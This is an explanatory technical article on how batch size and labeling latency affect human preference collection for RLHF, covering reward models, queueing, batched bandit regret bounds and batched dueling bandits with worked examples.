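# Batch Size and Latency in Collecting Human Feedback for Preference Learning

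## What label batches and labeling latency are

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. A developer typically sends thousands of questions to paid labelers and waits days or weeks for the answers, so it sends most of the questions in a batch before seeing the answers to the others. The number of questions in the batch (batch size) and the wait for answers (latency) are separate quantities, and either can make the answers less useful.

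Some developers replace people with AI judges, which answer almost immediately. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments went into the newest models. The delays described here apply to the human judgments.

### One comparison, from prompt to policy update

A comparison is one human judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes its running example from a public dataset called PRISM. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The labeler prefers the second answer. Developers ask for comparisons in large part because picking the better answer is much easier than writing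 an ideal one.

Before labeling starts, someone has to pick a prompt and produce two responses to it. In the standard setup, both responses come from the policy, which is the model being trained. The policy draws words at random from the probabilities it assigns, so one prompt can yield two different responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's public dataset of 40,476 comparisons, in which the two responses to each prompt instead came from two different models out of a pool of 17. The prompts came from collections of real ChatGPT conversations.

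Three to five labelers then judged each pair independently. They picked one of six answers, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid. They also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. They could search the web but not ask a language model.

Wang and colleagues then checked the labels for quality, discarding every pair that any labeler had called invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three ratings that agreed best. If those three lay more than two points apart on the scale, they discarded the pair; otherwise, they averaged the three and rounded the result. They kept ties in the published data but didn't train the reward model on them. Checks of this kind can remove a lot of data. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark labeled by a small group of PhD students, lost 15% of its samples to disagreement between labelers and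 another 23% to poorly defined judging criteria. At a 15% loss, a team that wants 10,000 usable comparisons has to send out nearly 12,000.

The surviving comparisons go into the reward model, a model that predicts how much people will like a response. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, the policy π maximizes

average of r(x, y) − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

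where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. The constant τ sets the price of moving. Without that price the policy tends to drift toward responses that the reward model overrates. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves. It needs the same human labels and therefore the same wait.

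### The Bradley-Terry model

People do not answer comparisons consistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated 74% of their "much better" judgments and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. So a reward model has to predict a probability, and the usual formula for it is one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

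P(A preferred to B, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, three points 95%.

To fit the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They run both responses in a comparison through the model and put the two scores into the formula to get the probability of the labeler's choice. Training then adjusts the parameters by maximum likelihood, making the observed choices across the whole dataset as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the other's, with a weight equal to one minus the probability of the observed choice. A choice with a predicted probability of 88% gets a weight of 0.12, and one with 27% gets 0.73. Liu and colleagues stress that only differences between scores matter.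 Adding five points to every response's score changes no probability, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning by itself.

The formula also can't represent circular preferences. If people favor A over B and B over C, it implies that they favor A over C, but people sometimes favor C over A. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) made this objection in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* and pointed out that Bradley-Terry reward models of the time predicted human choices only about 70% of the time. Two years later, the reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reached 72.8% on clear preferences, but on a different task, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. If people reproduce only 74% of their own clear preferences after three days, though, some of the remaining error must come from the labels and not from the formula.

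### Batches, rounds and latency

A label batch is a set of comparisons that the learner (the training procedure and the people who run it) chooses before receiving an answer to any of them. A round is one cycle of choosing a label batch, receiving the answers and updating the models. Theorists separate rounds in the same way. In *A tight bound for the clique query problem in two rounds* (2021), a paper on searching graphs, a question may depend on answers from earlier rounds but not from its own.

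Adaptivity is the ability to choose the next comparisons based on earlier answers. For a fixed number of questions, more rounds allow more adaptivity. *Provably Efficient High-Dimensional Bandit Learning with Batched Feedbacks* (2023) divides T decisions into L batches. When L equals T, each batch contains one decision, so the learner can use each answer before making the next decision.

*Learning Partitions with Optimal Query and Round Complexities* (Saha, 2025) studies a problem that illustrates how much adaptivity can reduce the number of questions a learner needs. The learner must sort n objects into k hidden groups by asking whether pairs of objects belong together. If it must ask everything at once, it needs on the order of n² questions. If it sees each answer before asking the next question, it needs on the order of nk, because it can compare each new object with one member of every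 group found so far. For 1,000 objects in 10 groups, that is roughly 10,000 questions instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Human preferences are noisier than the answers in this problem, so we should not expect the same ratio for them.

Latency is the time from sending a comparison to a labeler until the labeler's answer can affect training. It includes the wait in the queue, the labeler's reading time, and the quality check, delivery and model update that follow.

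People often mix up four quantities here, partly because two of them go by the name "batch size".

| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label batch size | Comparisons chosen before any of their answers arrive | 10,000 comparisons |
| Gradient minibatch size | Comparisons averaged in one step of fitting a model | 64 comparisons |
| Latency | Time from sending a comparison until its answer is usable | Two weeks |
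| Policy update interval | Time between changes to the policy that writes the responses | One month |

The gradient minibatch is a computing choice. Doubling it changes how the fitting runs but not which questions each labeler sees. The other three are easiest to distinguish in extreme cases.

Suppose a developer sends 50,000 comparisons to an enormous workforce and has every answer within an hour. Latency is very low, but the label batch is very large. The responses being compared are still fresh when the answers arrive, but the developer had to choose all 50,000 questions before seeing any of the answers.

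Suppose a learner sends out one comparison a minute and each answer takes two weeks. The label batch size is one, but the learner is not fully adaptive, because it picks each comparison without the answers to the previous 20,000 or so. If it waited for each answer before asking the next question, it would collect only 26 answers a year. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) treats batches and delays as distinct problems: in the first, B experiments run at the same time, and in the second, decisions are made one at a time but can draw only on results from B or more steps back.

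In a third case, a labeler answers within five minutes on Monday, but the team refits its reward model only on Fridays. The latency is four days, and faster labelers would barely shorten it. *Smooth Sequential Optimisation with Delayed Feedback* (2021) describes the reverse, a learner that updates far more often than its slowest answers arrive, each time using whatever has come in. A team could refit daily in this way even if some labelers took two weeks.

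The policy update interval can change independently of label collection. A team can run thousands of policy updates against one fixed reward model without buying new labels. More frequent updates don't change labeling latency, but they make the responses awaiting labels go out of date sooner.

### How many comparisons are in flight

In-flight comparisons are those that the learner has sent out and that labelers have not yet answered. Their average number follows from Little's law, a theorem of queueing theory:

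in-flight comparisons = labeling rate × latency

At 10,000 labels a week and a latency of two weeks, 20,000 comparisons are in flight at any time.

Little (2011) proves the law in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* by plotting the number of waiting items against time, over a period of length T that starts and ends with none waiting. With comparisons as the items, the average number in flight is A/T, where A is the area under the curve. Each comparison adds to that area for as long as it waits, so A is also the total waiting time, and N comparisons wait A/N each on average. They arrive at a rate of N/T, and multiplying that rate by the average wait gives A/T, the average number in flight.

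The proof does not require steady arrivals or a particular order of work, so the law holds even if labelers slow down at weekends. Any two of the quantities give the third. A team with 30,000 comparisons outstanding at 10,000 a week has an average latency of three weeks, even if nobody timed individual comparisons. The count and the latency must use the same endpoint. If latency runs until an answer can affect training, the count must include answers that are in a quality check or awaiting delivery. As Little emphasizes, the law describes what happened and does not forecast. If the team sent out comparisons twice as fast to the same labelers, latency would probably increase too.

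Two schedules can also have the same average number of comparisons in flight but differ in how many earlier answers the learner lacks. Suppose the learner sends 20,000 comparisons every second Monday and gets all the answers back exactly two weeks later. The average in flight is again 20,000, but the learner has every answer from earlier batches when it sends a new one. If the new batch is listed in order, the first comparison lacks no earlier answers and the last lacks 19,999, for an average of about 10,000. In the steady stream, every comparison lacks 20,000. *Sequential Batch Learning in Finite-Action Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) similarly treats batching as a delay that shrinks from B − 1 steps for the first item in a batch of B to zero for the last. The learner controls this delay by choosing B, unlike the delay from a slow workforce.

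### From offline to online collection

A budget of 100,000 comparisons can be divided into different numbers of rounds. In offline collection, there is one round of 100,000, and all the labels arrive before training starts. Ten rounds of 10,000 is batched collection. In online collection, labels arrive continuously while the policy trains. Its ideal limit is 100,000 rounds of one comparison each, but latency makes this too slow to be useful with human labelers.

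The middle of this scale has several names. Ye and colleagues call it iterative RLHF, and use it because updating a large language model after every pair would cost too much. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, call it "batched on-policy" learning, with batches the size of a whole dataset, and concede in a footnote that the term is loose. Near the online end, the system in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) updates both the reward model and the policy as choices come in.

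Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the scale from offline to online training with a single number s, the number of training steps between updates to the model copy that writes the responses. Offline training has s = ∞ and online training has s = 1, and they also tried 5, 10 and 100. Their labels came from a reward model or an automatic answer checker, so changing s changed the age of the responses without adding any wait for human labels.

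That is a second meaning of "online", and the literature switches between the two. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) defines online preference optimization by how close the training data is to the current policy and doesn't mention when the labels come back. Lambert observes that "on-policy" is used with similar looseness, meaning data from the latest policy in reinforcement learning but often data from the same family of models in preference work.

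### The two costs of waiting

Waiting for labels can make the learner choose less informative comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first response wins. It also grows with how much the two responses differ in the features that the reward model uses. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and under 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. To find evenly matched responses, the learner needs a reasonable reward model, which it gets from earlier labels. If those labels haven't arrived, it requests new ones for comparisons whose outcome it could have predicted.

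Waiting can also make a comparison stale, meaning that its responses came from an earlier policy and no longer resemble what the current policy writes. Ye and colleagues cite an early RLHF run in which the trained policy's probability for a response was on average more than e^25 times the starting model's, a factor of about 70 billion. Even an accurate label on the old responses may give little information about the new ones. In Lanchantin and colleagues' instruction-following tests, refreshing the responses every ten steps raised the win rate on one benchmark to 82%, from 53% when they were never refreshed.

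Either problem can occur without the other. If the policy stays frozen while the reward model learns, no response goes stale, and late answers hurt only the choice of questions. If the learner picks its comparisons at random, batching doesn't make those choices worse, and only staleness remains. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is close to this second case. Wang and colleagues sampled prompts by topic, complexity and language, without regard to earlier answers, so a thousand small rounds would have produced much the same questions as one large one. But they drew the responses from models that were popular in August 2024, seven months before the dataset came out in March 2025.

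## How few rounds of feedback a learner can manage with

Theorists have used a simplified task called the multi-armed bandit problem to work out how much a learner loses by getting its answers in batches. With three or four batches of the right sizes, a learner does almost as well as it would if it saw every answer immediately.

### Bandits and regret

In a bandit problem, a learner has T trials. In each trial it picks one of K options and receives a random reward. Each option has its own average reward, which the learner doesn't know. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and theorists call the options arms. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (Tuynman and Degenne, 2025) traces the model to a 1933 paper by Thompson on medical trials.

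Suppose a developer must serve each of 60,000 conversations with one of two versions of a chatbot. The reward is 1 if the user gives a thumbs-up and 0 otherwise. If version A gets a thumbs-up in 60% of conversations and version B in 50%, the gap between their average rewards, written Δ, is 0.1. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, compared with always making the best choice. With two options, it equals the gap times the number of trials spent on the worse one. If the developer gives 5,000 conversations to version B, the regret is 500 thumbs-ups.

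Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, split the T trials into M batches. As with label batches, the learner sees a batch's rewards only after the batch ends. With M = 1, the rewards arrive too late to inform any choice, and with M = T, the learner is fully adaptive. The model doesn't cover answers that arrive continuously after a delay.

The learner doesn't know the gap in advance, so theorists often judge a method by its regret at whichever gap is worst for it. With two options, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order √T for a fully adaptive learner, or about 245 for 60,000 trials, and of order T for a learner with a single batch, or 60,000. These orders leave out constant multipliers (and, in places below, logarithmic factors), so they can be used to compare schedules but not to predict actual losses.

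### Two batches, step by step

With two batches, the natural plan is to explore and then commit. The learner splits the first n conversations equally between the two versions, then gives all the rest to whichever version did better.

Exploring adds nΔ/2 to the regret, because half of the n conversations go to the worse version. The gap Δ between the two versions can't exceed 1, so this is at most n/2.

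Committing costs something only if the wrong version happened to do better in the first batch. Perchet and colleagues bound the probability of that by exp(−nΔ²/16). A wrong choice costs Δ in each remaining conversation, so the expected loss is at most

T × Δ × exp(−nΔ²/16)

A wrong choice is very unlikely when the gap is large and does little harm when the gap is tiny. The expression is largest at Δ = √(8/n), where it equals about 1.7 × T/√n.

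A longer first batch therefore raises the loss from exploring and lowers the loss from committing. If n is 100, the loss from committing can be on the order of 60,000/√100 = 6,000. If n is 10,000, the loss from exploring can be on the order of 10,000. Ignoring constants, the two losses are equal when n = T/√n, which gives n = T^(2/3). The regret is then also of order T^(2/3). For 60,000 conversations, the first batch and the regret are both about 1,530.

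No two-batch method can improve on this rate. The learner has no feedback during the first batch of n trials, so if the gap is large, it loses reward on the order of n there. It can't reliably detect a gap much smaller than 1/√n from n trials, so with a gap of about that size, it loses on the order of T/√n in the second batch. Whatever n is, at least one of these losses is of order T^(2/3) or more. Perchet and colleagues credit the two-batch rate to Somerville and Maurice, who proved it for normally distributed rewards.

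The extra rounds are useful in this problem because the learner doesn't know the gap, Δ, and so doesn't know how hard the two versions are to tell apart. If it knew the gap, two batches would be enough to match full adaptivity, because it could make the first batch just long enough to distinguish them. Its regret would then be of order log(TΔ²)/Δ, or about 64 for a gap of 0.1.

### Why good batches grow

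The same balancing works for any number of batches. After t trials, the learner has probably detected any gap much larger than 1/√t. If it still hasn't identified the better option, the gap is probably smaller than that, and each further mistake adds less than 1/√t to the loss, so the next batch can be longer. If that batch ends at trial t′, the loss is at most on the order of t′/√t.

To keep every batch's loss at the same level a, the learner ends the first batch at a and each later one at a times the square root of the previous end point. The end points are then a, a^(3/2), a^(7/4) and so on, up to a^(2−2^(1−M)) for the last of M batches. That last end point has to equal T, so

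regret = a = T^(1/(2−2^(1−M)))

The exponent falls quickly toward 1/2, its value under full adaptivity.

| Batches | Exponent of T | Worst-case regret for T = 60,000, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1,530 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 540 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 350 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 290 |
| Fully adaptive | 1/2 | 245 |

Going from one batch to two removes more than 97% of the regret. A fifth batch takes off only another 60 or so.

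These figures depend on choosing the batch sizes well. Perchet and colleagues compare three schedules, each optimal, up to logarithmic factors, on a different measure of performance. With four batches and 60,000 trials, the batch sizes are roughly as follows.

| Schedule | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Geometric | 16 | 230 | 3,600 | 56,200 |
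| Minimax | 350 | 6,300 | 22,200 | 31,200 |

The arithmetic schedule, which uses equal batches, is simple and common in clinical trials, but the learner spends T/M trials exploring before it can act on any results. With a gap of 1, it loses 7,500 in the first batch, compared with about 175 under the minimax schedule. Equal batches minimize the largest absolute difference between the learner's regret and the best achievable at the same gap, but Perchet and colleagues conclude that this measure is of little use when M is small.

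In the geometric schedule, each end point is a fixed multiple of the one before, here about 16. This schedule minimizes the largest ratio between the learner's regret and the best achievable regret at the same gap. Its tiny first batch helps when one option is obviously better, but its worst-case regret is higher, about 970 with four batches.

The minimax schedule derived above minimizes worst-case regret. Its batches also grow, but less steeply. The schedule should equalize regret across batches, because if one batch contributes more than the others, moving some trials out of it can lower the total. *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (Arya, 2025) applies the same principle to a harder problem, in which the best option depends on the situation.

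Perchet and colleagues also ran simulations with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6. They compared five-batch schedules with UCB2, an established method that updates much more often. With normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, five minimax batches gave lower regret than UCB2 with roughly 50. UCB2 did better in most of the other settings, though not when rewards had frequent extreme values. Perchet and colleagues estimate that a medical study that has to wait six months for each result would take 1.5 years with minimax batches and, because of the extra batches, up to 28 years with UCB2.

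### How many batches are enough

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended these results from two options to any number. In each batch except the last, the learner tests all remaining options equally, then drops every option whose average trails the leader's by more than chance would plausibly explain. In the last batch, it uses only the best remaining option. With K options, the worst-case regret is √K times the rate in the table above, up to logarithmic factors.

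For T trials, about log log T batches are enough to reach the fully adaptive worst-case rate, and no method can reach it with asymptotically fewer. With M batches, regret exceeds √T by a factor of T^(1/(2(2^M − 1))). Because 2^M − 1 roughly doubles with every added batch, this factor shrinks to a constant once 2^M is about as large as log T. That happens at about four batches for 60,000 trials and about five for a billion.

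Gao and colleagues simulated 50,000 trials with three options, one with an average reward of 0.6 and two with 0.5. Four batches were enough to bring regret close to that of a standard fully adaptive method. This agrees well with the theory, although an experiment with only one gap between average rewards can't test the worst case over all gaps.

A learner needs more batches to do nearly as well as possible at every gap, not just the worst one. At a gap of 0.5, which is easy to detect, a fully adaptive learner's regret is on the order of 20. A learner on the four-batch minimax schedule gives half of its first 350 trials to the worse option and so loses almost 90, which is well below the worst-case figure of 350 but several times more than necessary. The gap-dependent guarantee that Gao and colleagues prove for geometric batches includes a factor of T^(1/M), where T is the number of trials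 and M the number of batches. For 60,000 trials, this factor is about 16 with four batches and 2.7 with eleven. About log T batches are enough to remove it, up to logarithmic factors. Their lower bound on the number of batches needed is slightly smaller, at log T divided by log log T.

All of this assumes that each option's average reward stays the same throughout, so that what the learner finds in early batches is still true later. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2020) also studies rewards that can change arbitrarily from trial to trial, with regret measured against the best single option in hindsight. Regret is then at least of order T/M, which is 15,000 for four batches and 60,000 trials, again with constants omitted. With two options and the same number of trials, matching the regret of a fully adaptive learner takes on the order of 170 batches.

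### Whether to choose batch sizes along the way

The schedules above fix every batch size before the first trial. A learner could instead use the results so far to choose the size of the next batch. This seems likely to help a lot, because the difficulty with few batches is that the learner doesn't know the gap, and early results provide information about it.

Choosing batch sizes along the way hardly helps in the worst case. Gao and colleagues proved a lower bound for learners that do this, and it is weaker than the bound for fixed sizes by a factor of only M², where M is the number of batches. They left open whether such learners can actually gain that factor. With four batches the factor is 16, so there could still be a useful practical gain, but the theorem rules out a better power of T. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a problem with a very large number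 of options, where similar options have similar rewards.

The learner has to choose the length of a batch before seeing its results. If the first 350 trials show no clear difference, the true gap could be 0.03 or 0.003, and the learner can't tell from the results so far which gap to plan for.

The benefit is clearer when there are many options and some trail the best by much more than others. Gao and colleagues' regret bound for fixed geometric batches grows with the number of options divided by the smallest gap from the best, as if every option were as hard to rule out as the hardest one. Esfandiari and colleagues let the learner shorten later batches as it eliminates options, and their bound grows with the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options, where Δ is each option's gap. If there are ten options, and one trails the best by 0.1 and eight trail it by 1, the first quantity is 100 and the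 second is 18. These are upper bounds, so the difference in actual regret may be smaller.

*The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (Jiang and Ma, 2025) studies problems in which the better of two options depends on the situation and the learner doesn't know how often the two are nearly tied. A fully adaptive learner loses nothing by not knowing this. With a fixed number of batches, not knowing it multiplies the learner's regret by a factor that grows as a power of T, even if the learner chooses its batch sizes along the way. The penalty disappears, up to logarithmic factors, at about log log T batches, the same order that Gao and colleagues found for the simpler problem.

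*Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a minimum number of batches for problems where each option's average reward is a weighted sum of known features. A learner needs at least three batches on average to achieve the best possible regret on each individual problem as T grows without limit, even if it picks the batch sizes at random.

### Finding a good option by the end

Regret is the right measure for the chatbot example because real users get the worse version while the developer is learning. Paid labelers, however, read bad responses as part of their job, and this costs the developer no more than having them read good ones. When they provide the feedback, only the quality of the final choice matters.

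Theorists call this goal pure exploration. In one version, the learner has a fixed number of trials and tries to minimize the probability of a wrong final choice. In the other, it tries to keep that probability below a set limit, such as 5%, using as few trials as possible.

The change of goal can reverse the advice. With two options and 60,000 trials already paid for, the learner can split the trials evenly in a single batch. If the gap is 0.05, the chance of picking the wrong option is below 1 in 10,000 by the error bound used earlier. The regret would be 1,500, but it would harm nobody. A second round would help only if the developer wanted to stop early and save money.

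With many options, rounds become useful again, because the learner can stop testing the ones that are clearly bad. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity*, studied this with coins. There are n coins with unknown chances of landing heads, and the learner has r rounds of tosses to find the k coins with the highest chances. Here Δ is the gap between the k-th and the next-best coin, and δ is the permitted error probability. Their algorithm needs on the order of

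(n/Δ²) × (log^(r)(n) + log(k/δ))

tosses, where log^(r) means taking the logarithm r times in a row, with results below 1 rounded up to 1. For 65,536 coins and logarithms to base 2, this term is 16 with one round, 4 with two, 2 with three and 1 with four. The number of logarithms it takes to bring n down to 1 is written log* n. It is at most five for any number of options that could arise in practice, which is why Agarwal and colleagues conclude that five rounds are enough. Earlier algorithms that discard half the coins each time would need about 16 rounds here.

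The algorithm saves rounds by discarding much more than half of the coins at a time. In its two-round version with k = 1, the learner tosses each of the 65,536 coins a moderate number of times and keeps only the best 4,100 or so. It then tosses each remaining coin nearly twice as many times and picks the best one. The first round can be imprecise because the best coin only has to finish in the top sixteenth. With a 5% error probability, the algorithm's formulas give a total number of tosses about 46% lower than with a single round. The saving is proportionally smaller than the drop from 16 to 4 because extra rounds don't change the log(k/δ) term.

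About 90% of those tosses fall in the first round. When the goal is to minimize regret, good batch sizes grow from round to round, because early mistakes can add a lot of regret and the learner needs some evidence before risking more trials. When losses don't count and the gap is known, the largest batch can come first, while many candidates remain.

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that, for a constant k, any algorithm that achieves the best worst-case number of tosses needs very nearly log* n rounds. They extended the method to comparisons by having the learner compare each option with randomly chosen opponents, so that the option's win rate replaces the coin's chance of heads. In batched dueling bandits, the learner sees only which of two options wins, and its performance is instead measured by regret over the comparisons themselves.

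The five-round result holds only if the learner knows a lower limit on the gap Δ before it starts. The number of tosses grows with 1/Δ², so a learner that assumes a gap of 0.01 when the true gap is 0.1 uses 100 times as many tosses as it needs. A learner that knows no lower limit can start by assuming a large gap and halve that assumed gap after each inconclusive batch. Going from 1 to 0.01 takes about seven halvings.

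That is roughly the best growth rate that theorists had found before 2025. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave an algorithm that finds the best option with a near-minimal number of trials in about log(1/Δ) batches on average, where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up. Tuynman and Degenne then proved that an efficient learner's number of batches must rise almost as fast as the logarithm of the problem's difficulty, measured relative to the easiest problem on which the learner must also be efficient. The pair's algorithm needs at most five batches if the learner knows the difficulty in advance.

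Jin and colleagues also have a version that uses three batches on average, but that guarantee holds only as the permitted error probability approaches zero. The logarithmic result is more relevant to a developer who would accept a 5% chance of error.

Choosing batch sizes during the run helps a learner use fewer batches while keeping the number of trials near the minimum. Jin, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Breaking the log(1/Δ₂) Barrier*, let the learner set each batch size from the results so far and got below the log(1/Δ) batch count, by an amount that depends on the particular set of gaps.

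Other developers can't choose their batch sizes, because their labelers handle about the same number of comparisons every week. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, studied equal-sized batches with a fixed total number of trials. They used sequential halving, in which the learner tests all remaining options equally, drops the worse half and repeats. Under conditions they consider practical, the final choice was no worse with equal-sized batches than with one trial at a time.

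## From bandit theorems to comparisons of model responses

In most of the problems above, the learner gets a separate reward for each option it tries. In preference learning, it finds out only which of two responses a person liked better. Theorists have proved similar results for this case. About log T rounds are enough for T comparisons, which means 11 to 16 rounds for 60,000 comparisons, depending on the base of the logarithm. But language models violate several assumptions behind these results, so a developer can't use the theorems to decide how many rounds to run.

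### Dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two of K options in each trial and sees only which one wins. Option i beats option j with a fixed probability of 1/2 + ε, where ε is the gap between them. With a gap of 0.1, i wins 60% of the time. An option that wins at least half the time against every other option is a Condorcet winner.

Suppose a developer has four finished versions of a chatbot and shows each user responses from two of them. Version A beats B and C 60% of the time and D 80% of the time, so A is the Condorcet winner. Each version's gap is the probability that A beats it minus 0.5, and the regret from one comparison is the average of the two versions' gaps. Comparing B with D gives a regret of (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2, and comparing A with B gives 0.05. Regret is zero only when A is compared with itself, which provides no information about which version is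 best. As with ordinary bandits, regret is a better measure for a product with real users than for paid labelers.

A Condorcet winner can exist even if the other options form a cycle, with B beating C, C beating D and D beating B. Many proofs need a more consistent ordering, so theorists usually add two assumptions. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 65% of the time, the larger of the two rates. The stochastic triangle inequality limits A's margin above 50% against C to the sum of the other two margins, 10 and 15 points, so A can beat C at most 75% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both assumptions and predicts that A beats C about 74% of the time.

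### Eliminating options in batches

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, adapted the elimination methods of ordinary bandits to comparisons. In the simplest version, the learner has B rounds and sets q = T^(1/B). In round r, it compares every pair of remaining options about q^r times. It then eliminates any option that lost to some other option by a clear margin, meaning that the other option's win rate in that round was above

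1/2 + √(log(6TK²B) / (2q^r))

This margin is wide enough that the learner eliminates the best option with probability at most 1/T. For the four chatbot versions, with 60,000 comparisons and four rounds, q is about 16 and the rule works out as follows.

| Round | Comparisons per pair | Win rate needed to eliminate the loser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Over 100%, so impossible |
| 2 | 244 | 68.6% |
| 3 | 3,833 | 54.7% |
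| 4 | Whatever remains | Lower still |

The first round eliminates nothing. In the second round, A beats D about 80% of the time and D drops out, while B and C almost certainly survive. B and C drop out in the third round, and the learner spends the remaining trials, about 47,000, on A alone. Total regret is about 960, and about 80% of it comes from the third round.

A learner that could check its results after every comparison, using the same margin formula, would have eliminated B and C after about 850 comparisons per pair. The batched learner could not check between 244 and 3,833 comparisons per pair. Apart from small constants, one round can overshoot the number of comparisons needed by at most the multiplier q, which is why the regret bounds contain the factor T^(1/B).

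For this all-pairs method, the regret is at most of order K² × T^(1/B) × log T / ε_min, where ε_min is the smallest gap between the winner and any worse option. The method assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. The guarantee is loose, though. For the chatbot example, the more detailed version of the bound, with its constants included, is about 74,000, which exceeds the regret from making the worst possible comparison 60,000 times.

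The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options, reaching 4,950 for 100 options. Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan compare fewer pairs by first drawing a small random seed set, about 10 options out of 100. In each round, the learner compares the seeds with one another, picks one that no other seed clearly beats, and compares every remaining option with that seed only. That takes roughly 145 pairs. If some option clearly beats the chosen seed, the learner keeps only the options that appear better than the seed and switches to comparing all pairs among them.

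The seeded method relies on the two stronger assumptions. Strong stochastic transitivity ensures that if any option clearly beats the seed, the best option beats the seed at least as often, so the learner doesn't discard the best option when it switches. The regret bound falls to order K × B × T^(1/B) × log T / ε_min, but the method can take up to 2B + 1 rounds because each stage has two steps.

### How the cost of few rounds shrinks

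Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan also proved that no method with B rounds can guarantee regret below order K × T^(1/B) / (B² × ε_min), even if both stronger assumptions hold. The factor T^(1/B) therefore appears in both the upper and lower bounds, but is divided by B² in the lower bound. The table gives both values for 60,000 comparisons.

| Rounds B | T^(1/B) | T^(1/B) / B² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 245 | 61 |
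| 4 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 2.2 | 0.01 |

Going from two rounds to four cuts the upper bound's factor by more than 90%, while going from eight to fourteen cuts it by less than half. The lower bound, in the last column, is too weak to show that a learner with this many comparisons needs more than about four rounds. It does show that the number of rounds must grow almost as fast as log T if regret is to grow only slowly.

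These bounds depend on the gap, so they are comparable to the log T results for ordinary bandits, not the log log T results, which concern the worst-case gap. Four rounds are enough for worst-case bounds but are unlikely to be enough for gap-dependent ones.

Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan ran 100,000 comparisons on four datasets: six search-ranking methods, 16 types of sushi and two artificial sets of 100 options. They set B to 16, which allows the seeded method up to 33 rounds. On all four datasets, the seeded method's regret was similar to that of RMED1, the best of three fully adaptive methods. The all-pairs method did well on the search-ranking and sushi datasets but much worse on the two with 100 options. The seeded method's regret fell as they raised B from 2 to 8 and then to 16. At 16, it was almost identical to RMED1's on the dataset they generated from a Bradley-Terry model.

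### Dropping the stronger assumptions

The all-pairs method works without transitivity, but its regret bound multiplies K² by log T. Later in 2022, Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan's *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* introduced a method that uses about log T rounds and assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. With the gaps held fixed, its regret is of order K² log² K + K log T. Only the second term grows with T, and it grows as slowly as in the best fully adaptive methods.

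At the start of each round, the learner lists, for each remaining option, the options it has so far beaten with moderate confidence. The option with the longest list becomes the candidate. The learner compares the options on the candidate's list only with the candidate, and compares all the others with every remaining option. Then it eliminates options by a stricter test, as before.

The extra comparisons for options that the candidate hasn't beaten prevent the wrong option from remaining the candidate indefinitely. Suppose option 2 has beaten options 3, 4 and 5, while option 1, the true winner, has so far beaten only option 2. Option 2 is then the candidate. If the learner never compared option 1 with the other three, option 1's list of beaten options would stay short and option 2 could remain the candidate. With the extra comparisons, the true winner becomes the candidate after a small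 number of rounds on average, and from then on the learner needs at most K − 1 pairs per round.

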